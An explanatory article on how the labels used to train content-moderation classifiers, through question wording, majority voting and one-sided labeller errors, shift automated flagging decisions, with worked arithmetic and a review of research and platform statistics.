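# Using AI to flag inappropriate content: how labels that encode a wrong or contested standard lead to wrong decisions

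## How automated flagging works and how a standard of right and wrong gets into it

Content moderation means deciding whether material posted online may stay up, and acting on that decision. Companies such as Meta, TikTok and YouTube write rules about what users may post, and use software to find the posts, images and accounts that break them. A July 2026 history by EFF, a US digital-rights group, lists the early tools: spam filters, blacklists of words, and hash matching, in which a program compares the digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with those of known child abuse images or terrorist videos. Word blacklists and hash matching only check whether an item is on a list, without judging what a new sentence means. In 2017 Facebook wrote that it had begun using AI to identify violent extremist posts. Platforms turned to AI much more in 2020, because the pandemic left them with fewer human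 moderators just as people were spending more time online.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to log each moderation decision with its reasons. The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* held about 3.8 billion decisions for the six months to early September 2026. These decisions covered shop listings as well as posts, and 43% were fully automated. TikTok removed 184.0 million videos worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, and automated detection accounted for 178.0 million of them, according to the South African news site IT-Online.

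Many of these systems contain a classifier, a model that scores how likely a piece of content is to belong to a category such as hate speech. The classifier gets its standard of what is acceptable from labels, which are people's recorded answers to a question about each example. The people who word the question, answer it and combine the answers therefore set the standard, whether or not they realize it.

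### One comment through the pipeline

Suppose one reader writes to another under a local newspaper's story about a planning dispute: "Say that at Thursday's meeting and see what happens to you." The comment and the votes and scores attached to it are invented.

The newspaper's written policy bans threats of violence. The newspaper chose that rule itself, as platforms usually do. In the EU, 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced a platform's own terms and conditions, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The rest dealt with content that someone had reported as illegal.

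To train a classifier to apply the rule, the newspaper needs labelled examples, so it pays a contractor, who shows comments to labellers. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) points out that platforms need labels that follow their own policy. But a policy can be long. The guidelines for Facebook's moderators that a whistleblower leaked in 2021 ran to 300 pages. The contractor shortens the newspaper's rule to a question that fits on a screen: "Is this comment threatening?"

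Five labellers answer it, three choosing yes and two choosing no. The contractor takes the majority vote and stores "violates" as the reference label, which everyone downstream will treat as correct. The stored label doesn't show that two labellers disagreed or that the vote was close. If 60% of all possible labellers would have answered yes, a different panel of five would have returned a majority for "no" about 32% of the time.

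In the next step, training, a program goes through many thousands of comments and adjusts the numbers inside the model until its scores are close to the reference labels. One doubtful label among thousands has little effect, but if many labellers share a habit, the model will reproduce it on comments that no labeller saw.

A month later another reader posts something similar, and the classifier gives it a score of 0.74. This usually doesn't mean there is a 74% chance that the comment breaks the rule. The best-documented case is Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores comments for "toxicity" and at its peak handled 500 million requests a day. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that its scores don't correspond to how common toxic comments are, how severe a comment is, or how many labellers would agree. Jigsaw normalised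 the scores against a collection that was half toxic and half not, a very different mix from real comment sections. Suppose 0.74 is an accurate probability on that collection, which means odds of about 2.8 to 1 that the comment is toxic. Where only 5 comments in 100 are toxic, the odds before anyone looks at the text are 1 to 19 instead of 1 to 1, so the same evidence gives odds of 0.15 to 1, or a probability of about 13%.

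Someone must also choose the threshold, the score at which the system acts, and the action it takes. According to Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, a publisher can use the same score to warn the commenter, help human moderators review comments, or let readers filter what they see. The newspaper sets its threshold at 0.7 and deletes whatever scores higher, including this comment.

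The comment's writer appeals. A moderator reads the whole exchange, decides that the two readers were arguing about who would win the vote on Thursday, and restores the comment. Since the DSA gave users in the EU the right to challenge moderation decisions, platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed, according to the European Commission. This figure doesn't measure the error rate of moderation as a whole, because users choose which decisions to appeal and many wronged users never appeal. Even after a successful appeal, the classifier will give the next comment of the same sort the same score unless the newspaper adds the reversal to its training data.

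### Counting the errors

A wrongful flag is an acceptable item that the system marks as a violation (statisticians call it a false positive). A missed violation is a violating item that the system leaves unmarked (a false negative). Suppose the newspaper tests its classifier on 1,000 comments, of which 50 break the rule:

| | Breaks the rule (50) | Acceptable (950) |
|---|---|---|
| System flags it | 40 correct flags | 20 wrongful flags |
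| System leaves it | 10 missed violations | 930 correctly left up |

Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 40 out of 60, or 67%. Recall is the share of violations that the system catches, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. Moving the threshold usually trades one for the other. If the newspaper raised it to 0.9, the system might flag only 28 comments, 25 of them real violations. Precision would rise to 89% and recall would drop to 50%. Any choice of threshold involves a value judgment about how many readers may be insulted to avoid wrongly silencing one, even if nobody at the newspaper has considered the question.

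Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is 97% in the table. That number is nearly useless here, since a program that flagged nothing would score 95%. Platforms' own reports also show that accuracy can be high when many violations are missed. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collected what eight platforms told the EU about their automated moderation in the second half of 2025. Facebook reported an accuracy of 1.00, a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.52, so by its own account it missed about half of the violations. YouTube reported an accuracy of 0.989 for user content but a recall of 0.0015, which, taken at face value, means its systems caught 15 violations in every 10,000.

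A deeper problem is that all of these measures compare the system's answer with a reference label. If the test labels came from the same question and the same sort of labellers as the training labels, a mistake common to both counts as a success. The newspaper's first comment has the reference label "violates", so deleting it would count as a correct flag and raise precision. Hartmann and colleagues found this circularity in research on Perspective. The labels in toxicity benchmarks usually derive from the labelling scheme behind Perspective's own training data, so a high score shows that the model's answers match the scheme but doesn't show whether the scheme is any good.

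### Models that read the policy

Jigsaw will switch Perspective off on December 31, 2026, partly because AI has advanced and fewer customers want a standalone tool, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Some of the work is passing to policy-reading moderators, which are language models that apply a written rule to an item instead of learning the rule from labelled examples alone. By March 2026, for example, Meta was testing moderation tools built on large language models, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

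OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a moderation model that anyone may download. The model takes a written policy and an item to check, and returns a verdict with its reasoning. A traditional classifier isn't given the policy, so it has to infer the rule from what the examples marked "unsafe" share and how they differ from the rest. If the newspaper decided to allow veiled threats or ban sarcasm, it would only have to edit a paragraph of the policy for gpt-oss-safeguard, whereas a traditional classifier would need new labels and retraining.

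Under this approach, the labellers' standard still affects the verdict alongside the written rule. People also choose the rule's wording, and small changes to it can change the verdict. A rule against "threats of violence" leaves it unclear whether the Thursday comment breaks it, while one against "threats of violence, including veiled ones" comes close to condemning the comment. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) advises developers on how to write a policy and how long to make it. Röttger and colleagues observe that gaps in guidelines are inevitable and force human labellers to use their personal judgement. A language model that meets the same gap has only its earlier training to rely on.

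That training contains people's judgements too. OpenAI built its internal policy reader, Safety Reasoner, by rewarding a model for matching the correct judgements of human experts on policy-labelling tasks. The company also used reference labels to test gpt-oss-safeguard. It gave the model several policies at once and counted an answer as accurate only if it matched the "golden set" labels for every policy.

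The two kinds of system also work together. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels could outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that reasoning through a policy is slow and costly at platform scale. For topics such as self-harm, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers in its own products to pick out relevant material, and sends only that material to Safety Reasoner. If the classifiers score a piece of content too low, Safety Reasoner never checks it against the policy.

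Labels can pass from an old system into a new one even less noticeably. *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a filter for chatbot prompts in Taiwan. The filter is Llama Guard, a language model that receives a safety policy with each prompt, trained further on about 16,000 local examples. People checked the violating examples. The acceptable ones, more than nine-tenths of the data, came from prompts that had scored low in a first screening by Perspective and OpenAI's older moderation service. A standard that Jigsaw's labellers had applied years earlier therefore helped define "acceptable" for a new model in another country.

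### Three ways a label can be wrong

Of the five labellers, Ana and Ben answered yes because they took "see what happens to you" as the promise of a beating. Dev and Ewa answered no because they thought the writer was predicting a loud and embarrassing evening. Carla agreed with Dev and Ewa about what the writer meant, but she answered yes because the question was whether the comment was threatening, and she found its tone menacing.

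The label Ana and Dev disagree on is contested, because each of them recorded one of several reasonable views. Contested labels are common wherever a rule depends on meaning or manners, and views can differ between places as well as between people. Chu and colleagues give the example of prompts about same-sex marriage, which may need different labels in Singapore and Taiwan even when both are in Mandarin. Some recent models have a third category, "controversial", for such items. This label reflects the disagreement accurately, but someone must still decide whether the items stay up.

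Carla's label is mismatched. She correctly answered the contractor's question, which was about threatening comments, but the newspaper's rule bans threats of violence. Her vote was also the deciding one, so if the contractor had quoted the rule, she and the majority would have answered no, and the classifier would have learned from the opposite label.

The simplest fault is a slip, a label that contradicts a rule everyone accepts. For example, Ben would always call the comment "I'll break your legs" a violation, but he clicks the wrong button. Slips can come from haste, boredom or not understanding the text. EFF cites a 2025 report by the Center for Democracy and Technology that found inaccurate labels in Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili data, partly because companies had hired few labellers who speak those languages.

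The stored votes look the same in all three cases. Röttger and colleagues similarly point out that when labellers give their own views and no answer counts as correct in advance, a disagreement may reflect a real difference in belief or a plain error. The labels alone don't show which, so someone has to go back and ask the labellers. If Ben saw the rule and his answer again, he would withdraw the answer. Ana would stand by hers. Carla would too, but she would agree that the comment doesn't break the rule. Using fifty labellers instead of five would outvote Ben's slip. It would measure the split between Ana and Dev more precisely but wouldn't resolve it. It could make Carla's error worse, because if most people find the tone menacing, having more of them answer the wrong question would make the wrong answer look more certain.

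Jigsaw's published definition of a toxic comment for Perspective requires that the comment be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also "likely to make someone leave a discussion". Hartmann and colleagues found that the labelling instructions let a labeller mark a comment as toxic on either ground alone. The difference matters because rudeness does not seem to always drive people away. In an experiment that they cite, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues (2025) found that removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time those people spent there, which suggests that rude posts often hold readers. A rude comment that keeps an argument going is therefore toxic under the labelling instructions but not under the published definition, even if every labeller follows the instructions correctly.

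Whether a label is mismatched depends on its use. Labels that suit a search for rude comments become mismatched when someone uses the resulting scores to find something else. Hartmann and colleagues point to a test by Gervais and colleagues (2025) on tweets from members of the US Congress, in which Perspective's scores, compared with human judgements of political incivility, reached an F1 of at most 0.33 at any threshold. (F1 combines precision and recall into one number, and 1 is perfect.)

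A system can also make wrong decisions when all its labels are correct. Training examples can't cover everything people write, so a classifier will misjudge some new comments. Other failures come from engineering faults that relabelling the training data would not fix. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each text, so a threat at the end of a long comment had no effect on the score. This limit was not in its published documentation. New America, a US think tank, describes a company that wrongly marked posts with certain hashtags as potentially offensive and attributed the error to an outdated algorithm.

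When context is missing, it is harder to tell whether the fault is in the labels or in the model's input. Perspective received each comment without the surrounding conversation, so it gave the same words the same score between old friends as between strangers. If the labellers had read the whole thread, the labels would be sound and the fault would be in the input the engineers chose for the model. If the labellers also saw only the comment, the labels are mismatched to the moderator's task, because the labellers judged the comment in isolation and the moderator must judge it as a remark from one person to another.

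## What the mathematics of wrong labels predicts

A few lines of algebra show how wrong labels change a classifier's decisions. The number of wrong labels matters, but whether the errors lean towards "violates" or "acceptable" often matters more.

### From label errors to wrong decisions

A classifier given a comment without its thread can't always determine whether the comment breaks the rule. Let q be the true chance that a comment with a given wording is a violation. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) separates this uncertainty, which perfect labelling would not remove, from labellers' errors. Let a be the chance that labellers mark an acceptable comment as a violation, and b the chance that they mark a violation as acceptable.

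A comment can get the label "violates" in two ways. It may be a violation that the labellers recognize, which has probability q(1 − b), or an acceptable comment that they get wrong, which has probability (1 − q)a. Adding the two gives

chance of the label "violates" = a + (1 − a − b)q

With enough examples, a classifier learns to give this number as its score, since its training rewards it for predicting what the labellers recorded. Suppose the newspaper now deletes every comment that scores above 0.5, meaning to delete whatever is more likely than not to break its rule. The score reaches 0.5 when

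q = (0.5 − a) / (1 − a − b)

This value of q is the real cut-off, the true chance of a violation at which deletion begins. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, proved the formula for errors that depend only on whether the item is truly a violation, with a + b below 1. (If a + b were exactly 1, labellers would be as likely to say "violates" about an acceptable comment as about a violation, and the labels would carry no information.)

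| Labelling errors | a | b | Real cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Equal in both directions | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Leaning towards "violates" | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Leaning strongly towards "violates" | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Leaning strongly towards "acceptable" | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.82 |

When a and b are both 0.2, the scores range only from 0.2 to 0.8, but the cut-off stays at 0.5. If b falls to 0.05 while a stays at 0.2, fewer labels are wrong, but the decisions get worse because the newspaper now deletes comments that have only a 40% chance of breaking the rule. Labelling experiments have measured one-sided errors of this kind.

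The lean can also differ between groups. Suppose labellers often mistake one group's dialect for hostility, so that a is 0.4 for its comments and 0.2 for everyone else's, with b at 0.05 for both. A classifier can recognize the dialect from spelling and vocabulary, so it will learn to repeat the labellers' mistake. If two comments each have a 30% chance of being a violation, the newspaper will delete the one in the dialect, which scores 0.565, and keep the other, which scores 0.425. If a rose above 0.5 for the dialect, the cut-off would fall below zero and the newspaper would delete everything written in it, including comments that are certainly harmless.

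If the newspaper knew a and b, it could correct the decisions by changing the threshold, without relabelling anything. Natarajan and colleagues' result implies that the right threshold is (1 + a − b)/2, which is 0.575 for most of the comments here and 0.675 for those in the dialect. *Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise* (2022) points out that the order of the scores also stays the same when the error rates are the same for everyone, so moderators who start with the highest-scoring comments would still see the most likely violations first. When the rates differ between two groups, the order can be wrong. The dialect comment with a 30% chance of being a violation scores 0.565, while a comment from outside the group with a 45% chance scores only 0.5375.

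A platform might try to fix this by requiring its classifier to catch the same share of violations in each group, but it would have to measure that share using labels that contain the same errors. Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, construct an example in which one group's labels are all correct and a quarter of the other's are wrong. Their classifier catches half of the positive cases in each group when measured against the recorded labels, but half in the first group and two-thirds in the second when measured against the true labels.

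### What more data can and can't fix

Random labeling errors in both directions slow learning. With a = b = 0.2, a comment with a 60% chance of being a violation scores 0.56, which is 0.06 above the threshold instead of 0.10. Since sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, the classifier needs about 2.8 times as many labels to place the comment on the correct side, but money can buy the extra labels. *Towards a New Understanding of the Training of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a simple neural network with enough noisy training data performed almost as well as one trained on clean labels, once the researchers had corrected the threshold.

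More data doesn't correct one-sided errors. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.05, additional labels only move the classifier's cut-off closer to 0.40.

In general, the newspaper can't estimate a and b from the labels it has, as *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (Bakshi and Maity, 2023) proves. When these error rates are unknown, the labels determine the best decision rule only if there are exactly two classes and both are equally common. Violations and acceptable comments are almost never equally common.

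Suppose the newspaper somehow knows that 20% of the comments in its sample are violations, but its labellers marked 30%. They may have caught every violation and wrongly marked 12.5% of acceptable comments, or they may have missed 30% of violations and wrongly marked 20% of acceptable comments. Both explanations produce the 30% figure. But a comment that scores 0.5 has a 43% chance of being a violation under the first, so it should stay up, and a 60% chance under the second, so it should come down.

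Clear-cut comments offer a possible way to estimate the error rates. A comment that is certainly acceptable has q = 0, so its score equals a, and one that is certainly a violation scores 1 − b. But these error rates apply to easy comments, and labellers surely get "I'll break your legs" wrong less often than an ambiguous remark. It is safer to have people whose judgement the newspaper trusts relabel a sample, though the newspaper must first decide whom to trust.

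### Majority votes and contested posts

The derivation assumes that labellers are equally likely to get any acceptable comment wrong. Majority voting breaks this assumption even when every labeller answers honestly and carefully. Suppose 40% of people find a post unacceptable, and the platform wants to follow the majority, so the right label is "acceptable". As in the newspaper example, a random panel of five will side with the minority about 32% of the time: three people object in 23.0% of panels, four in 7.7% and all five in 1.0%. The figure would be 6% if 20% of people objected, and under 1% if 10% did. The errors are therefore concentrated on contested posts.

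A larger panel helps only if it represents the right people. With 25 labellers instead of five, the error rate on the post that 40% dislike falls from 32% to 15%. But if 60% of the labellers a contractor can hire misread some phrase as a threat, a panel of five will return the wrong label 68% of the time, and a panel of 25 will return it 85% of the time.

Human labeling errors also depend on particular features of the text more than the algebra assumes, so a model can learn them as if they were part of the rule. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) found that robustness to randomly flipped labels did not carry over to errors that people had made.

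*Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) objects that a majority label leaves out the people who disagreed, even when it correctly records the majority's view. One alternative is to train on soft labels, which record the share of labellers who chose each answer, but the platform must still either remove the post or leave it up.

### Rare violations and wrongful flags

When violations are rare, a low error rate can still produce more wrong flags than right ones. If 1% of a million posts violate the rules, a classifier with 95% recall catches 9,500 of the 10,000 violations. If it also flags 2% of the 990,000 acceptable posts, it makes 19,800 wrong flags, so about two flags in three are wrong. To make nine flags in ten correct at the same recall, the platform would have to cut the wrongful-flag rate to about 0.1%. If one-sided labels instead raised the rate from 2% to 3%, the platform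 would wrongly flag another 9,900 posts, more than all the violations it catches.

Human labellers who went through the million posts with a = 0.02 and b = 0.05 would also produce 9,500 correct "violates" labels and 19,800 wrong ones. Most of the "violates" labels in a training set drawn at random from a platform's posts could therefore be wrong, even if the labellers were right 98% of the time.

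Researchers often report ROC AUC, a measure that is insensitive to how rare violations are. It is the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen violation higher than a randomly chosen acceptable item, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) tested a model with a popular design from a public competition on toxic comments. Its ROC AUC was 0.973, but its precision was 0.527, so almost half of its flags were wrong according to the test labels.

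### Separating inconsistency from disagreement

Gordon and colleagues were mainly concerned with the test labels. They wanted to compare a classifier's decision with each labeller's considered view instead of the majority vote. Because a single answer may be a slip, they first had to estimate how often people give answers they wouldn't normally give.

A person's primary label for a comment is the answer they would give most often if asked many times with no memory of their earlier answers. Let p be the probability that any one answer differs from the primary label. When someone labels the same comment twice, the two answers conflict if exactly one of them differs from the primary label, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). Researchers can therefore measure how often people contradict themselves and solve for p.

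The competition's data, collected by Jigsaw, suited this method because it contains 1.8 million comments, most labelled by four to ten people, and about 100,000 cases where a person labelled the same comment again. Gordon and colleagues grouped the comments by how divided the labellers were, because people are less consistent on borderline comments. In the group that includes comments with a 6 to 4 vote for "toxic", people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which makes p about 0.176.

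The next step removes the estimated slips from the vote. It is the earlier formula run backwards, with a and b both equal to p:

share who really hold the view = (observed share − p) / (1 − 2p)

For the 6-to-4 vote, this gives (0.6 − 0.176)/(1 − 0.352), or about 65% for "toxic" and 35% against. About a third of people therefore seem to have a settled view that the comment is acceptable. If carelessness had caused most of the split, the correction would have moved the "toxic" share close to 100%.

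Finally, the researchers drew ten labels for each comment from these corrected shares and checked the classifier's decision against each one. They did the same for a hypothetical perfect classifier that always predicts the majority label.

| | Against majority labels | Against individual primary labels |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictor, ROC AUC | 1.000 | 0.734 |
| Perfect predictor, precision | 1.000 | 0.774 |
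| Perfect predictor, recall | 1.000 | 0.494 |
| Real model, ROC AUC | 0.973 | 0.726 |
| Real model, precision | 0.527 | 0.514 |
| Real model, recall | 0.827 | 0.499 |

The perfect predictor's recall is 0.494, so about half of all settled "toxic" judgements concern comments that most labellers would leave up. The real model's ROC AUC is already within 0.01 of the perfect predictor's, so better engineering could raise it only slightly. Slips explain only a small part of the drop. The perfect predictor's ROC AUC was 0.697 against the raw individual labels, which include slips, and 0.734 after the slips were removed.

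Other contested tasks also had low ceilings. A perfect predictor would agree with 62.6% of individual judgements about the credibility of news articles (from only 50 articles) and 79.5% of those about adult content. By contrast, it would agree with 99.7% of judgements about which sense of a word a sentence uses.

These estimates are rough. Where nobody has labelled an item twice, the method predicts each person's answer from the answers of people with similar views. On the toxicity data, this version gave a ceiling of 0.806 instead of 0.734. The researchers also checked the method on comments that the same person had labelled at least three times, using that person's most frequent answer as the primary label. The correction closed 35.5% of the gap between the measured ROC AUC and the value for those labels.

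Repeat labelling would catch a slip like Ben's in the newspaper example, but not a mismatched label like Carla's, because she would answer the contractor's question the same way every time. The method would record her answer as a settled view.

It is also debatable whether a moderation system should aim to agree with individuals. In Stanford HAI's *Why AI Struggles To Recognize Toxic Speech on Social Media* (2021), Gordon said that more precise definitions of hate speech may not solve the problem, because labellers then suppress their real views to give the "right" answer. This hides useful information from a platform that wants to know how its users will react. But a platform that wants labellers to apply its written policy intends them to set their own views aside, and a low agreement score may only show that many people dislike the policy.

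### Software that looks for wrong labels

Nobody can check millions of labels by hand, so engineers use software to find the suspicious ones. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes a method that needs only the labels and a classifier's scores. It divides the data into, say, four parts, trains a classifier on three and scores the fourth, and repeats this until every comment has a score from a classifier that never saw its label. For each label, it then averages the scores for that label across the comments that carry it. Suppose comments labelled "violates" have an average violation score of 0.7. A comment labelled "acceptable" becomes a suspect if its violation score is 0.7 or more. A comment scoring 0.6 does not, even though the classifier's estimated probability of a violation is above one half. Using each label's own average allows for classifiers that are overconfident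 about one category. The engineers can then delete the suspects or have people check them.

The method works well enough to be useful. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, ran it on ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. Five people reviewed each suspect label that was checked. On average, they confirmed 51% of these as errors, and the researchers estimated that at least 3.3% of all labels were wrong. Results varied a lot between datasets, with reviewers confirming 725 of 1,310 suspects among film reviews but only 54 of 275 in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the errors the method picked out in CIFAR-10 did not match well with those that people recognize.

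The proof that the method finds errors exactly assumes that every item has one true label, that errors depend only on that label, and that labellers get each category right more often than wrong. An error that the labellers share breaks these assumptions. Suppose they mark 90% of acceptable comments containing a reclaimed slur (an insult that its targets have adopted for themselves) as violations. Whichever three parts of the data the classifier trains on, it learns to give such comments a violation score of about 0.9. The software then accepts the wrong labels, because they match the prediction, and reports the correct 10% as errors. If the engineers delete the reported comments automatically, every remaining comment of this kind is labelled a violation.

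*Generalizable Error Modeling for Human Data Annotation* (2023) gives the same warning about model-based error detection in general, which works less well where the model and the labellers consistently misread the same kind of item. For example, *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reviewed all 400,000 scanned pages in the standard dataset for document classification and found about 10.5% of the labels wrong. The best reported model nevertheless agrees with 98.8% of the test labels. If the test set has the same error rate as the whole dataset, that model must reproduce nearly nine in ten of the wrong labels. It may be copying some of them from the training data, which contains near-duplicates of about a third of the test pages.

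A more powerful model may enlarge the blind spot. In the 2021 study of ten test sets, larger image models matched the original labels of mislabelled pictures more often than smaller models did, and the corrected labels less often.

*Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning* (2023) proposes a variant of confident learning for labels that are biased against particular groups, and tests it on hate-speech posts about young adults and about seniors. It searches for wrong labels in each group separately, so the overall average doesn't hide a high error rate in one group. But if labellers mislabel most of a group's acceptable posts, the wrong label becomes the norm for those posts, and the search has no reliable pattern of correct labels to compare it with.

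Human review doesn't remove the blind spot if people see only what the software selects. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a model that disagreed with 597 of 1,922 labels in a hate-speech test set. Two researchers read those 597 posts and judged 335 of the labels problematic. They did not review the other 1,325 posts in this way, so any error that the model shared with the labellers remained in the data.

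### Which label is true

Every formula here measures departures from a true label, but the mathematics can't supply that label. The creators of the document dataset never published definitions of its categories, so Larson and Leach had to write criteria before they could count errors, and different criteria would have given a different count. Most people would probably accept a sensible definition for a scanned letter, but they might not for the Thursday comment. The votes are the same whether Dev or Ana read the comment correctly. If Dev did, Ana's answer is an error that raises a, which implies that the classifier deletes too much. If Ana did, Dev's answer is an error that raises b, which implies that the classifier deletes too little.

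*Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025) used its own guidelines to recheck a hate-speech dataset and counted 48.7% of the labels as errors. The guidelines take account of who is speaking and in what sense. Many of the errors it describes come from ignoring that context, for example when a post quotes a slur or the poster uses the word about themselves. Under a policy that banned the word in every context, a "violates" label on such a post would be correct.

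## Experiments on how the labelling question changes the label

The contractor in the newspaper example asked labellers whether a comment was threatening and stored "violates" when most said yes. This assumes that people who call a comment threatening would also say it breaks a rule against threatening comments. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (*Judging facts, judging norms*, 2023) tested that assumption and found that people are less willing to say a rule has been broken than to say the features it bans are present. The researchers suspect that developers routinely train rule-enforcing systems on answers about features, and name Perspective as an example, but few companies publish their labelling questions.

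### Asking about features and asking about violations

Balagopalan and colleagues invented four codes and collected 2,000 photographs or comments for each. An item breaks a code if it has any of three features.

| Code | Banned features | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing at an office or school | High skin exposure; text or pictures on the clothes; short shorts or a short skirt | Under 8 points |
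| School meals | High sugar content; a significant amount of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
| Dogs in an apartment building | Large; not well groomed; appears aggressive | 15 to 20 points |
| Comments on a forum | Negative remarks about race, religion, gender or similar characteristics; threats; obscene language | Under 8 points |

Labellers in the feature group said whether each feature was present in an item, without seeing the code. A program then turned each labeller's answers into a fact-based label, recording a violation if any answer was yes. Labellers in the rule group read the code, said whether the item broke it, which gave a judgement label, and then said which features justified their answer. Twenty people from each group labelled each item, and nobody worked in both groups for the same code.

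The fact-based labels were harsher on average for all four codes. The two labels should match, because each code bans an item exactly when it has one of the features. The gap in the table is the extra share of labellers whose answers implied a violation. The rule group was also less likely to report 11 of the 12 features.

For each item, the researchers also tested whether the two groups differed by more than chance would explain. They found a significant difference for 37.8% of the meals but only 3.5% of the comments, with clothing and dogs in between. The figure was 63.3% for contentious meals, where at least a fifth of the feature group's labels differed from the rest.

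The comments are the most relevant of the four to content moderation, but their results are the weakest. At the significance level the researchers used, chance alone can make as many as 5% of items look different, so the 3.5% found here is no evidence that the question mattered for any particular comment. The test could also have missed real effects, because with 20 labellers in each group, a comment that splits one group evenly needs a gap of at least 30 percentage points to pass. Across all 2,000 comments, there was a small but statistically significant average shift. Perhaps it was small because "threatening" and "obscene" already sound like accusations, unlike "large" and "fried", but the experiment did not test this.

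The gaps would probably differ in size on a real platform. The researchers picked items in which at least one banned feature could arguably be present, while most posts on a platform are clearly harmless. All 3,373 labellers also worked through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and lived in the United States or Canada.

### Possible explanations for the gap

The labels may have differed because the rule group knew more about the situation. A dress that seems modest at a party can seem revealing at an office. To test this explanation, the researchers gave another group the feature questions with a sentence of context, such as that the aim was to find comments that were "respectful" or meals that were "healthy and wholesome". On average, this group's labels still differed from the judgement labels for all four codes. The context made no significant difference to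 the fact-based labels for meals and dogs. For comments, it raised the share of items with a significant difference from about 4% to 10%, more than expected by chance.

The researchers ran two more checks on part of the data. In one, they asked whether an item complied with the code instead of whether it violated the code. In the other, they asked for the verdict after the features instead of before. Neither change significantly affected the answers. The order could have mattered, because a study by Simon and Mahan found that jurors were less likely to convict if they first had to estimate how likely it was that the defendant had committed the act.

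Part of the gap may come from how the program combines the answers. Someone in the feature group has three chances to report a feature wrongly, and one such error is enough to record a violation. If labellers wrongly reported each absent feature 5% of the time, and these errors were independent, about 14% of acceptable items would get the label "violates". Someone who gives a single verdict has only one chance to make an error. The extra chances for error can't easily explain why the rule group reported fewer individual features, but people who had just cleared an item may have wanted their next answers to match.

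The same arithmetic applies when software answers the questions. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026) describes a labelling system that splits a rule on borderline sexual content into 17 parts. A language model checks each video against every part, and the system marks the video as a violation if any check is positive. If each check were wrong about 1% of acceptable videos, and the errors were again independent, the system would wrongly flag about 16% of acceptable videos.

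### What classifiers learn from the two kinds of label

Balagopalan and colleagues then trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested them on new items, using judgement labels as the correct answers. For all four codes, the classifiers trained on fact-based labels wrongly flagged more items, as the formula for one-sided label errors predicts. They were also less accurate, by about as much as when the researchers added 20 to 40% noise to the training labels or removed 50 to 95% of the data.

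For comments, switching from fact-based to judgement labels improved a small language model's accuracy by 5.54%. Using a larger model with the fact-based labels improved accuracy by only 2.12%. However, the comment classifiers' performance varied considerably, and the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant in some paired tests. The researchers report that the pattern of extra violations also appeared in a larger existing collection of comments.

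All of these results depend on taking the judgement labels as correct. If the researchers had taken the fact-based labels as correct instead, the same lenient verdicts would have counted as missed violations, and the classifiers trained on them would probably have looked too lax. The experiment shows that the two kinds of label are not interchangeable, but saying that one kind produces errors requires a separate argument that the other is right.

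### Whether lenient labels are more accurate

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that the rule group was giving the benefit of the doubt. Wrongly accusing someone of breaking a rule may harm them, while a mistake about a feature only misdescribes a photograph. Suppose a labeller is 60% sure that a comment is a threat, whichever question she is asked. If the question is whether the comment is threatening, she says yes, because it probably is. If the question is whether the writer broke a rule, she may feel that a wrongful flag is twice as bad as a missed violation. She should then say yes only if she is more than two-thirds sure, so she says no.

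This is a sensible way to reach a verdict, and judgement labels are the better choice if a platform wants to predict how careful moderators would decide. But the labeller has already decided how much worse a wrongful flag is than a missed violation, and the stored label doesn't record that decision. If the platform also sets a high threshold to protect innocent users, it gives the writer the benefit of the doubt twice. Giving the writer the benefit of the doubt also favours them over the person who may have received a threat.

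In seven experiments reported in *Excuse Validation*, Turri and Blouw found that when someone broke a rule blamelessly, roughly half of people denied that any rule had been broken. Their explanation is that people want to avoid indirectly blaming someone who doesn't deserve it. This instinct can do harm in content moderation. A user who publishes a stranger's home address by accident has broken a rule against publishing addresses, and the address needs to come down whoever is at fault. The platform can decide not to punish the user, but if a labeller has marked the post "acceptable" to spare the user blame, the platform may never find it.

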